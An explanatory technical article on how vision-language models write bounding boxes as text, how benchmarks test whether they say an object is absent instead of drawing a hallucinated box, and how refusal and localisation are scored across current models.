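# Hallucinated boxes and refusal in vision-language models that write coordinates as text

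## How a language model writes a bounding box

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model, is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Many VLMs can locate objects as well as describe them. When a user asks "where is the red cup?", the model answers with a bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses the object, given as four numbers for its left, top, right and bottom edges. Some systems use a separate component to produce the box. In a simpler and common design, the language decoder, which writes the model's sentences, also writes the four numbers. Researchers call the task of locating a described object visual grounding, and they call the phrase that picks out the object, such as "the dog behind the bench", a referring expression.

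When the target object is not in the image, the correct response is a refusal, which here means saying that the target is absent, not declining a harmful request. Many models write a box anyway, which is called a hallucinated box. A model can also box the wrong object when the target is clearly visible, which is called a wrong-object box. The two errors look alike in the output, but they may have different causes, and a method that catches one may miss the other.

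Suppose someone asks a robot arm for a screwdriver, but the table in front of its camera holds only a cup, a pen and a wrench. The control software passes the request to a VLM and sends the gripper to the middle of whatever box the model returns. If the model writes a box around the pen, the arm picks up the pen.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which for text are words, pieces of words or single digits, so an image must first be converted into tokens. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes how one widely used open model does this. The software resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches of 14×14 pixels and computes a list of features for each. A small network then merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one visual token of the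 size that the language model takes as input. Each visual token therefore covers 28×28 pixels, and a 1280×720 photograph, resized to 1288×728, becomes 46 × 26 = 1,196 visual tokens.

The decoder reads these tokens as one long row, together with the tokens of the request. It computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, the software picks one (usually the most probable), and the decoder runs again with that token added to the row. *CoME-VL* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a box with corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Leaving out the markers that open and close the box, it is

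p(box) = p(x₁) · p(y₁ | x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂),

where every factor also depends on the image and the request. The right edge thus depends on the left edge already written, and ordinary decoding never goes back to correct it. Where a coordinate takes several digits, each factor splits again: after a first digit of 3 in a three-digit number, the edge lies somewhere from 300 to 399.

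The box's location seems to be largely determined before the model writes the first digit. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, trained a linear probe, a small model that reads a property from another model's internal vectors (its hidden states), on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used the hidden state at the position where the answer would begin. On RefCOCOg, a standard collection of photographs with referring expressions, the probe explained 68% of the variance in the position of the box centre, against 6% when the model was not given the image. *LOCUS* (2026) also predicts the location from a hidden state, which saves decoding steps. A small added head drafts the whole box from one hidden state, and the VLM checks the draft's coordinate tokens in a single parallel pass, keeps those before the first disagreement and corrects the token where it occurs. This check compares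 the draft with what the model would have written anyway, so it does not test whether the object exists.

### Coordinate formats

Models differ in what the four numbers mean and in how many tokens they take. For a box whose corners lie at (320, 288) and (640, 576) in a 1280×720 image, three current formats come out like this:

| Format | Model | What the decoder writes | Tokens per box |
|---|---|---|---|
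| Absolute pixels | Qwen2.5-VL | 320, 288, 640, 576, digit by digit | about 15 with separators, more for four-digit values |
| Grid from 0 to 1000 | Qwen3-VL | 250, 400, 500, 800, digit by digit | about 15 with separators |
| Quantised coordinate tokens | Rex-Omni | one dedicated token each for 250, 400, 500 and 800 | 4 |

The Qwen Team has argued for both absolute pixels and the grid. In the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, it defended absolute pixels because relative coordinates fail to represent the true size and position of objects. Nine months later, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it switched to the grid because the grid handles varying resolutions and aspect ratios better and makes the output easier to use. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) present Rex-Omni, which reuses the last 1,000 entries of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's vocabulary as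 coordinate tokens. They chose this format because it shortens the output and makes coordinates easier to learn, since each one becomes a choice among exactly 1,000 options.

There is little evidence on which format locates objects best. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) found some indication that plain numbers work better than bins, but no in-depth comparison. One drawback it noted is that a model writing plain digits may use the same learned representation for "3" in a coordinate as in a count of apples. *Hi-Token* (2026) takes a middle course, with a separate token for each combination of axis, decimal place and digit. This gives 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 token types, and each box takes 12 tokens. On the RefCOCO family of test sets, this scheme beat a tuned version of the one-token-per-coordinate scheme, so the choice of tokens does affect accuracy.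 Localisation tests can't show whether it also affects refusal.

### Converting a box and measuring its error

To draw a grid box on the image, software multiplies the horizontal values by the image width and the vertical values by the image height, and divides by 1,000. For the grid box [250, 400, 500, 800] on the 1280×720 image:

- left edge: 250 × 1280 / 1000 = 320
- top edge: 400 × 720 / 1000 = 288
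- right edge: 500 × 1280 / 1000 = 640
- bottom edge: 800 × 720 / 1000 = 576

If the object really occupies (352, 288)–(672, 576), the written box is the right size but 32 pixels too far left. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Here, each box has an area of 320 × 288 = 92,160 pixels. They share 288 × 288 = 82,944 and together cover 2 × 92,160 − 82,944 = 101,376, so the IoU is 82,944 / 101,376, or about 0.82. Ma and colleagues, like most of the field, count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

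Reading coordinates under the wrong convention turns a good answer into a wrong box. If the same four numbers are read as pixels, the box runs off the bottom of the image and has an IoU of only about 0.16 with the true one. Conventions vary between model families, so *LookAnything* (2026) had to swap the axes of Gemini's answers and rescale those of models whose coordinates run to 999 before it could compare them. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) checked for such a mix-up after Qwen3.5 models scored close to zero on a medical benchmark whose 9,630 questions never specify a coordinate system. It scored the same answers both as pixels and as grid values. The best mean IoU under either reading was 13.3%, against 72.6% for an earlier model made for the task, so misread coordinates did not cause most of the failure.

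Standard training scores each token as right or wrong, regardless of how far off a coordinate is. Jiang and colleagues point out that writing 32 instead of 33 counts as a miss, though the eye would not notice the difference, while a box with three perfect coordinates and one wildly wrong one gets a fairly small penalty. They added a second stage of training that rewards overlap directly. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, this raised Rex-Omni's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and spurious boxes) from 68.2 to 72.0 when a match required an IoU of 0.5. At the very strict requirement of 0.95, the score hardly moved, from 15.8 to 15.9. Most of the gain came from fewer spurious boxes, not tighter ones. That fits their other criticism of the first stage, which is that its example answers always contained the right number of boxes, so the model got no practice in deciding how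 many to write, including whether to write none.

### A box without a score

A conventional object detector, by contrast, proposes many candidate boxes, 300 per image in the set-up of Ma and colleagues, and gives each one a score. Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. If none survives, the result is an empty list, so the detector needs no separate output to indicate that the object is absent.

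A detector's scores don't guarantee that its boxes are correct. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the detector Grounding DINO was asked for a red apple and marked every apple in the picture. Scores also aren't comparable across detectors: the threshold that gave the best F1 on COCO was 0.24 for DyHead, 0.37 for Grounding DINO and 0.78 for DETR. Still, an operator who sees too many false boxes can raise the threshold.

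A box written as text comes without a confidence score. Average precision, the standard measure for detectors, ranks boxes by their scores, and Jiang and colleagues stopped using it because multimodal models often lack reliable confidence estimates. The Qwen Team kept it for one detection benchmark in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* but set the confidence of every box to 1.0, so the scores could not rank the boxes. The decoder computes a probability for each token it writes, but only experiments can show whether those probabilities separate good boxes from bad ones.

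The model therefore has to write "no object" as an answer. Rex-Omni writes the word "None" where the coordinates would go. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-VL to output `{"no_target": true}`. In both cases, the model either refuses or begins a box at the start of the answer, and once it has begun a box, only coordinates fit the format. Most requests in localisation training data are for objects that are in the image, although the Qwen Team included some categories that were not in the image in the training queries for Qwen2.5-VL.

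Users can also forbid refusal in the prompt. *Point-It-Out* (2025), a benchmark for robot-related tasks, uses a prompt for Qwen models that forbids the answer "there are none" and adds that "the object always exists!" This is reasonable when every test image contains its target, but it would be a mistake in a robot's control software, where the target may be absent.

### Where size and position come from

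Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, altered the visual tokens just before they entered the language model and measured the effect on the box. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the more recent InternVL-3.5 8B. LLaVA-1.5 is an older, simple design that uses a 24×24 grid of tokens per image, while InternVL-3.5 reads a small version of the whole image alongside enlarged tiles. The test set held 2,248 objects from COCO, each the only one of its category in its image. The scores below are success rates in percent, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

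| Change to the visual tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object's tokens replaced by an average token | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| 16% of all tokens, chosen at random, replaced | 33.7 | 43.8 | 70.5 |
| Tokens shuffled inside the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The object's own tokens, roughly a tenth of the image, carry nearly all the evidence for the box. Replacing a larger number of tokens elsewhere has little effect on the prediction. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from inside the object into one or two rings of tokens around it, the predicted box grew to match. The size of the box seems to depend on how far the object-like tokens extend, whether or not they form a coherent picture. The researchers call this containerization.

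They also conclude that the arrangement of tokens inside the object hardly matters, but their results only partly support this. Shuffling those tokens barely changed LLaVA's score but cut the score of InternVL, the newer model, nearly in half.

The collapse after a full shuffle shows that position depends on the order of the whole row of tokens. The same shuffle barely affected the models' ability to name the objects in the image (InternVL fell from 83.3% to 81.2%, and both LLaVA models improved slightly). So a model can detect that a dog is present with almost no usable information about where it is.

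It is less certain how the decoder recovers a two-dimensional layout from a one-dimensional row of tokens. Linear probes could recover a token's position from the early layers of the vision encoder but barely from the last ones. Position became readable again inside the language model, peaking around layers 12 and 13 in the LLaVA models and at layer 7 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the language model rebuilds the layout, using the image corners as anchors. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that the encoder's output may still carry position even when a linear probe fails to find it. Its experiments altered that output for images of coloured squares, and the answers shifted as expected if the output carries both the order of the squares and their absolute positions.

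Schaumlöffel and colleagues traced localisation to a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The heads that matter most for naming an object are largely different, but switching them off also made the boxes worse. The researchers take this to mean that the model first identifies the object and then locates it. If the same order holds when the queried object is absent, a hallucinated box would start as a false identification. Their data cannot show this, because they deliberately excluded hallucinations from the test set. Before the experiments, they painted each object out of its image and kept only the cases in which the models then stopped reporting it.

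### Possible outcomes

A request for a box can end in seven ways. The examples return to the robot and its screwdriver.

| Target | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Correct box | a box that fits the screwdriver |
| Present | Loose box | a box on the screwdriver that takes in half the table or only the handle |
| Present | Wrong-object box | a box on the wrench beside it |
| Present | Over-refusal | "there is no screwdriver" |
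| Absent | Refusal | "there is no screwdriver" |
| Absent | Hallucinated box | a box on the pen |
| Either | Unreadable output | text from which the software can extract neither a box nor a refusal |

Some of these boundaries depend on the scoring. If a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct, a loose box at 0.4 and a box around the wrong object at 0 are both scored as wrong, although the gripper might still pick up the screwdriver using the loose box.

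Unreadable output is easy to confuse with refusal. The instructions for filtering bad training data in *Vlaser* (2025), a model for robot control, give typical cases: a point at (1500, 2000) on a grid that ends at 1000, a box [100, 200, 50, 300] whose right edge is left of its left edge, and the answer "It's on the table" with no coordinates. In one of their tests, Ma and colleagues treated any answer without a readable box as a refusal. That rule works for a robot, which should not move in either case, but it can count garbled coordinates as recognition that an object is absent.

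Some robot systems already include a check against hallucinated boxes. The pipeline in *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) first prompts Qwen2.5-VL to answer 1 if it sees the object and 0 if it doesn't, and requests a box only if the answer is 1. This check takes little compute, but the model can also wrongly answer that an absent object is present. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked their three models about objects that had been painted out of images, the models wrongly answered yes in 56 to 70% of cases.

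## How tests with absent objects are built and scored

Whether a model refuses depends partly on how much the request differs from the image. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* that more capable models detect gross mismatches but still do poorly when only an attribute or a relation is wrong. A refusal score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test's builders made the target absent.

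### Ways to make the target absent

The table lists the main methods, roughly from easy to hard. All the requests refer to one imagined photograph of a woman with a red umbrella standing beside a brown dog wearing a collar.

| Why nothing in the image fits | Request |
|---|---|
| The category does not occur in the image | "Is there a bicycle in the image?" |
| The expression comes from another image | "the man cutting the cake" |
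| A person looked at the image and wrote an expression that nothing fits | "the child under the umbrella" |
| The expression describes a lack, and no object has that lack | "the dog without a collar" |
| One detail of a true expression has changed | "the woman with the blue umbrella" |
| The image has changed and the expression has not | "the woman with the red umbrella", after an editor turned the umbrella blue |

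POPE, a common test of object hallucination, asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. The model never has to write a box, so a good POPE score does not show that it would refuse to write one for an absent object. Yang and colleagues' training method made every model they tried it on refuse more queries for absent objects, but the POPE score they report only rose from 83.6 to 83.7.

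Borrowing an expression from another image takes little work because the expressions already exist. *KnowDR-REC* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with photographs of people whose descriptions require outside knowledge, such as "the 2022 Nobel laureate in Physics". It shuffles the images and expressions at random, which usually produces an obvious mismatch. D3, a benchmark for detecting objects from descriptions, stays closer to the original scene. According to Yang and colleagues, it pairs each expression with several unrelated images from the same context.

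The gRefCOCO dataset adds human-written expressions that match several objects or none. A writer who can see the photograph can describe a plausible but absent object, such as a child under the umbrella when the photograph shows an umbrella but no child.

D3 also contains descriptions of absence, such as "refrigerator without fruit", which are easy to mistake for absent queries. If the image shows an empty refrigerator, the right answer is a box around it. The query is absent only if every refrigerator in view holds fruit. Many of D3's queries do lack a target, however. *FindIt* (2026), a benchmark that collects thirteen localisation datasets, drew 1,000 queries from D3 with an average of 0.47 true boxes each. At most 470 of these can have a target, so at least 53% have none.

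Changing one detail of a true expression produces harder queries. *FineCops-Ref* (2024) alters expressions in five ways: replacing an object, an attribute or a relation, or swapping two attributes or two objects. A language model picks the replacement word so that the new expression is false but differs only slightly from the true one. For example, "in front of" might become "behind". In the training sample that Yang and colleagues drew in proportion to the original data, replaced objects made up 36% of the absent queries, replaced attributes 26% and replaced relations 20%. An overall refusal rate on such a mix gives the most weight to replaced objects, which are probably the easiest to notice.

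Jin and colleagues altered expressions more systematically. They had GPT-4o break each expression into a subject, a relation, an object and a time, changed exactly one of the four, and had GPT-4o write a fluent sentence from the result. For example, the 2022 laureate might become the 2012 laureate. A model that detects the people in the photograph accurately can still produce a hallucinated box because it lacks the knowledge of who won the prize in which year, and better vision would not prevent that error.

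Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension*, used the same approach on a larger scale. Their benchmark, OpenRef, has 32,735 expressions for 17,586 images, including street scenes, drone footage and scenes in bad weather. A multimodal model created the queries about absent objects by altering colours, directions, category nouns or proper names in true expressions, and people then inspected them.

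For its test set only, *FineCops-Ref* also includes cases where the builders kept the expression and generated an altered image, again in five types. *New Dataset and Methods for Fine-Grained Compositional Referring Expression Comprehension* (2025), a longer account of the same benchmark, argues that altered images test a model's visual parsing more thoroughly than altered expressions do. The wording also cannot give the answer away, because the expression is true of the original image. Visible traces of editing could still do so, and the builders filtered out images that were too easy to recognise as altered.

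### GroundingME

*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which absent queries have no target because a detail in the description is wrong. Of its 1,005 items, 201 are absent queries, called rejection items. The other 804 have a target and test whether a model can tell similar objects apart (204), follow spatial descriptions (300) or find objects that are tiny or partly hidden (300).

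The rejection items come from SA-1B, a large collection of crowded, high-resolution photographs. Software listed the object categories in each photograph and drew boxes around their instances. Gemini 2.5 Flash then described each object, using the full image with the object framed in red. Finally, human annotators chose the items and revised the boxes and descriptions. They dropped every category with fewer than three instances in the image and took most items from categories with more than five, so a model can't succeed just by finding the only car in a photograph.

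For present queries, the annotators corrected any errors in Gemini's descriptions. For rejection items, they added a factual error or kept one that Gemini had made. There are about 50 items for each of four types of error. The supplement to *GroundingME* gives an example of each, shortened here:

| Type of error | Description given to the model |
|---|---|
| Appearance | an oval foil balloon, mostly red, with a white stripe and yellow circles on either side |
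| Component | a young child wearing pink flip-flops with white soles on both feet |
| Text | a coiled white VGA cable in a blister pack with a green price label reading "180" |
| State | a maroon SUV with its doors closed and its front end crushed |

In each case, something in the description doesn't match the photograph. The descriptions are also long, with a median of 40 words across the benchmark, compared with an average of 3.6 in RefCOCO, so the model must find one false detail among many true ones.

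Because the task is subtle, Li and colleagues checked whether people could do it. Annotators decided whether to reject each of 100 items, 51 of which were rejection items, and got 91 right. The supplement reports a precision of 88.24% and a recall of 93.75% for rejection, but these figures fit 51 rejection items only if precision and recall are swapped. In that case, the annotators rejected 45 of the 51 and wrongly rejected 3 of the 49 queries whose target was present. They missed about one rejection item in eight, either because they overlooked the error or because the label was questionable, so a model that refused 88% of these items would do about as well as they did.

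A detail that one VLM invented unprompted is likely to mislead other VLMs, so keeping Gemini's mistakes also makes the test items hard in a realistic way. These items may be especially hard for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 25 models the benchmark evaluates.

### What can spoil a test

A borrowed expression may happen to fit its new image. Many photographs contain a man in a blue shirt, for example, and if a model boxes him, the scorer counts a correct answer as a hallucinated box. Altered expressions carry the same risk, particularly in crowded scenes. If a photograph shows six cars, changing "red" to "white" may make a description of one car fit another. Software cannot reliably rule this out, so Jin and colleagues checked every altered expression by hand to make sure that nothing in the image fitted it, and did the same for the shuffled pairs.

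The wording can also reveal the answer. If altered expressions sound odd ("the umbrella holding a woman"), a model can learn to refuse odd sentences without looking at the image. *FineCops-Ref* filtered out implausible expressions for this reason. For their human check, Li and colleagues drew the queries for objects that were present only from the group whose descriptions resemble those of the rejection items, so that annotators couldn't tell the two apart by style.

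A model that helps to build a benchmark may have an advantage on it. Wu and Zhang used Qwen3-VL to describe their images and draw the first boxes, which people then corrected. Qwen3-VL-8B got the best localisation score of the models they tested. It may be the best model, since it also leads on RefCOCO in their comparison, but expressions built from Qwen3-VL's descriptions may also suit it better than they suit its competitors.

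**Prompts.** A prompt can rule out refusal explicitly, as in *Point-It-Out*, or implicitly, by asking for exactly one box. The *GroundingME* prompt asks for at most one box, tells the model to make sure that every detail matches, and specifies `{"bbox_2d": null}` as the output if nothing does. In their basic setting, Jin and colleagues asked for a box as in an ordinary localisation test and counted every box on an absent query as an error. In a separate setting, they asked only whether the described person was in the image, using equal numbers of present and absent queries so that a model could not score well by always answering "no".

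The same model can perform very differently in the two settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a box for 79.3% of absent queries in the basic setting, but answered 82.0% of the yes/no questions correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on the present queries, it must have answered "no" to at least 64% of the absent ones. So some of its hallucinated boxes probably came from the form of the request and not from a failure to notice the mismatch. Allowing a model to refuse doesn't always stop it from writing boxes. Yang and colleagues report that a model without refusal ability, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B by their description, keeps writing boxes even when the prompt tells it to output "None" for missing objects. Qwen3-VL-4B, their other main starting model, refused more than half of the absent queries before they trained it.

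**Parsers.** The usual scoring rule, which *GREC* (2023) set out for gRefCOCO, counts any answer without a box as correct when the queried object is absent. Output that the parser cannot read can therefore be mistaken for a refusal. *FindIt* treats such output as an empty list of boxes, which counts as a missed object when the object is present but would look like a refusal when it is absent.

Small changes in the requested format can make a model's answers unreadable to the parser. *FindIt* asked Qwen3.5-9B for boxes in JSON, a structured text format in which each value has a name. When the name was `bbox_2d`, the parser could read the answers to all 50 test queries, and the F1 score was 77.7. When it was `bbox`, `box_2d` or either of two other names, the parser could read none of them, and the score was 0. Those queries all had targets. If the targets had been absent, a model that wrote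 a box every time would have scored 0% on refusal under the *GREC* rule with `bbox_2d` and 100% with any of the other names.

A misread coordinate convention, by contrast, ruins the score on present queries but leaves the refusal rate unchanged, because a misplaced box still counts as a box. When *FindIt* requested each box as a centre point with a width and height, Qwen3.5-9B kept writing corner coordinates. Its F1 score was 0 when the parser expected the centre format and 78.4 when it read the same answers as corners.

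A careful test requires the model to refuse explicitly, for example with `null` or "None". It counts unreadable output separately and reports how often the output was readable. Li and colleagues found that 98.61% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers followed the requested format, and they repaired the rest with fixed rules, so parsing errors could do little to distort that model's result.

### Scoring boxes and refusals

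The two basic measures score present and absent queries separately. P-acc is the share of present queries that the model locates correctly, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. N-acc is the share of absent queries that it refuses. *GREC* defines N-acc as TP / (TP + FN), where a "true positive" is an absent query for which the model wrote no box.

P-acc counts both wrong-object boxes and over-refusals as failures on present queries, so it does not show which error a model made. *GREx* (2026) therefore also lists T-acc, the share of present queries for which the model reports some target, right or wrong. If a model has a T-acc of 95% and a P-acc of 70%, it refused 5% of present queries and wrote a bad box for 25%.

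Some expressions have several targets, such as "the two people on the bench". *GREC* introduced Precision@(F1=1, IoU≥0.5) for such cases, and recommends it as the principal metric. The scorer first matches the predicted boxes to the true ones and then computes an F1 score for each query:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of matched boxes, FP the number of unmatched predicted boxes, and FN the number of true boxes that the model missed. The metric is the percentage of queries with an F1 of exactly 1. If the model finds both people but adds a box around a passer-by, F1 is 4 / (4 + 1 + 0) = 0.8, and the query counts as wrong. On an absent query, F1 is 1 if the model writes no box and 0 otherwise.

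When no query has more than one target, this metric equals joint accuracy, the share of all queries for which the model gives a correct box if the target is present or refuses if it is absent. *GREx* points out that if every query has exactly one target, the metric reduces to the ordinary localisation accuracy used on RefCOCO.

### How the mix of queries decides the winner

Joint accuracy is a weighted average of P-acc and N-acc. If π is the share of present queries in the test, then

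score = π · P-acc + (1 − π) · N-acc

Whoever assembles the test chooses the weight π. Yang and colleagues score *FineCops-Ref* with three present queries for every absent one, so π = 0.75. In *GroundingME*, 804 of the 1,005 items are present queries, so π = 0.80. Jin and colleagues' yes/no questions have π = 0.5.

In an invented example, Model A locates 90% of present targets and never refuses, so its P-acc is 90 and its N-acc is 0. Model B scores 70 on both.

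| π | Model A (90, 0) | Model B (70, 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 67.5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 70 |

B scores 70 whatever the mix, while A scores 90π, so they tie at π = 70/90 ≈ 0.78. The shares in *FineCops-Ref* and *GroundingME* fall on either side of that value, so these benchmarks would rank the two models in opposite orders despite their seemingly similar mixes, even if each model had the same P-acc and N-acc on both.

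The example shows that a model with a higher combined score is not always better, although Yang and colleagues call such a model "strictly superior" and write that the difference is not a matter of preference. One model is better at every π only if it is at least as good on both P-acc and N-acc and better on one of them. Otherwise the ranking depends on how often users ask for things that aren't there. A warehouse robot with an accurate stock list may work at π = 0.99, while a person searching old photographs for a lost ring may be closer to 0.1.

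The formula also weights all errors equally. Suppose a failed present query carries a penalty of 1 and a hallucinated box carries a penalty of c. At π = 0.9, the expected penalty per 100 queries is 9 + 10c for model A and 27 + 3c for model B, so A is better only when c is below 18/7, or about 2.6. If picking up the wrong object is three times as bad as failing to fetch the right one, B is the better choice even though its joint accuracy is 11 points lower. Readers can do this calculation with their own π and penalties if a paper reports P-acc and N-acc separately.

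### Scoring a warning signal

Some methods try to predict which boxes are wrong by giving each box an error score, such as one minus the model's average token probability. A higher score means the box is more likely to be wrong. Evaluating these methods requires measuring how well the scores rank the boxes.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage as a system accepts more boxes, starting with those that have the lowest error scores. Coverage is the share of boxes the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted boxes that are wrong. The invented example below has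 five boxes, and the last two columns give coverage and risk if the system accepts the box in that row and all those above it.

| Error score | Box | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | wrong | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | correct | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | wrong | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | wrong | 100% | 60% |

There are three wrong boxes and two correct ones, which makes six pairs of a wrong box and a correct one. The wrong box has the higher error score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If an operator accepts the 40% of boxes with the lowest error scores, half of those are wrong, because one wrong box scores lower than one of the correct boxes. This share of wrong boxes among those accepted is the risk. It depends on how common errors are, but AUROC does not, so a signal with the same AUROC gives a much lower risk on a model that seldom errs.

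AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test. If a signal perfectly separates hallucinated boxes from correct ones but carries no information about wrong-object boxes, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 when 90% of the errors are hallucinated boxes. When only 10% are, it falls to 0.55. An AUROC measured on a mixture of present and absent queries therefore can't show that a signal detects wrong-object boxes, so this has to be tested separately on present queries.

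Wu and Zhang bring confidence into the refusal score itself. They object that N-acc gives the same zero to a model that writes one hesitant box and to a model that writes five confident ones. Their alternative for OpenRef is N3R, short for Negative Relative Rejection Reliability:

N3R = (1/N) · Σᵢ Πₖ (1 − cᵢₖ)

N is the number of absent queries, and cᵢₖ is the confidence of the k-th box written for query i. For a VLM that gives no confidence scores, cᵢₖ is the mean probability of the box's coordinate tokens. A refusal scores 1, since there are no boxes to multiply over. One box with a confidence of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and two such boxes score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

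A model can therefore raise its N3R without refusing more often, by being less certain of its hallucinated boxes. On OpenRef queries with ordinal terms, such as "the third from the left", GLM-4.6V refused 17.4% of absent queries but had an N3R of 41.4%, because it still scored about 0.29 on average on the queries it failed to refuse. N3R can also rank models differently from refusal rate. Over the whole benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 refused more often than GLM-4.6V (73.5% against 70.6%) but had a lower N3R (75.1% against 78.7%).

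The extra credit is useful only if the software that receives the boxes checks their confidence. Without that check, a gripper moves to low-confidence and high-confidence boxes alike. Comparing N3R across models also assumes that their confidences mean the same thing, which is doubtful when one model averages over a dozen digits, another averages over four coordinate tokens, and a detector such as Grounding DINO outputs its own scores.

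## How often current models draw a box around nothing

Most models almost never refuse the absent queries in *GroundingME*, each of which describes a real kind of object with a false detail. Li and colleagues tested 25 models in late 2025. They switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, in the models that had one. The prompt allowed the models to answer `null`, but 16 of the 25 refused none of the 201 absent queries.

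| Absent queries refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 7.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 6.0% | Llama 4 Maverick |
| 5.5% | Llama-Nemotron-8B |
| 3.0% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| 2.5% | Llama 4 Scout |
| 1.5% | InternVL3.5-8B |
| 1.0% | Seed-1.6-Vision |
| 0.5% | GLM-4.5V, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| 0% | Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B, 8B, 32B, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B), Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, InternVL3.5-A28B, MiMo-VL-7B, Keye-VL-1.5-8B, MiniCPM-V-4.5, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.2 24B, Phi-4-Multimodal |

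Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, refused 14 of the 201. Human annotators rejected about 88% of the absent queries in their sample.

The highest total score on the benchmark was 45.1%, from Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them per token. All of that score came from present queries, where it located the object about 56% of the time. A program that always answered `null` without opening the image would score 20.0%, beating 14 of the 25 models.

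Some of the zeros carry little information. Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemma and Mistral located about 2% or fewer of the targets that were present, so they failed at the task as a whole. The Qwen3-VL models locate objects well and follow the requested format, but they still wrote boxes for every query whose target was absent.

Li and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 out of the comparison because the models' boxes were badly displaced under every coordinate convention they tried. Their refusal rates would still have been useful, since displaced coordinates don't affect them. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tools to crop and enlarge the image. It refused 9.5% of the absent queries, more than any model in the table, although its total score was only 12.4%.

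### Thinking mode

Li and colleagues repeated the test on seven models with thinking mode on. Each cell below gives the percentage scores without thinking, then with it.

| Model | Absent queries refused | Similar objects told apart | Spatial descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 → 4.5 | 61.3 → 52.5 | 26.3 → 43.0 | 31.0 → 34.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.0 → 9.5 | 75.0 → 65.7 | 47.3 → 70.0 | 39.5 → 46.9 |
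| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.0 → 5.5 | 63.2 → 53.4 | 30.0 → 53.3 | 35.7 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 0.0 → 5.5 | 69.6 → 65.2 | 49.7 → 73.7 | 45.1 → 49.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.5 → 4.0 | 52.9 → 52.5 | 42.0 → 45.3 | 32.1 → 34.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.0 → 5.0 | 44.1 → 46.6 | 19.3 → 28.7 | 18.6 → 24.1 |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 1.0 → 1.5 | 59.8 → 59.3 | 58.7 → 72.7 | 42.6 → 46.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models can learn to reject by thinking, but the effect is small. Qwen3-VL-32B gained the most, with 19 refusals out of 201, while Seed-1.6-Vision refused only one more query than before. Most of the increase came from spatial descriptions.

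The Qwen models also got worse at telling similar objects apart, by 4 to 10 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the task, which depends more on perception than on reasoning. Over-refusal may also contribute, because the descriptions in this group resemble those of the absent queries, and a model that checks details more strictly may reject some true ones, but the published scores do not separate refusals from bad boxes. Qwen3-VL's two modes are also separately trained releases, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning.

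A model can identify a mismatch and still write a box, as Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking did in one of two answers. The description was of a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the child in the photograph, also light-haired, wore a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. In one answer, the model listed the differences and output `null`. In the other, it noted the same differences, wrote that the description might contain an error, and boxed the child. This guess could be helpful in conversation, since people do misdescribe things, but the prompt required every detail to match.

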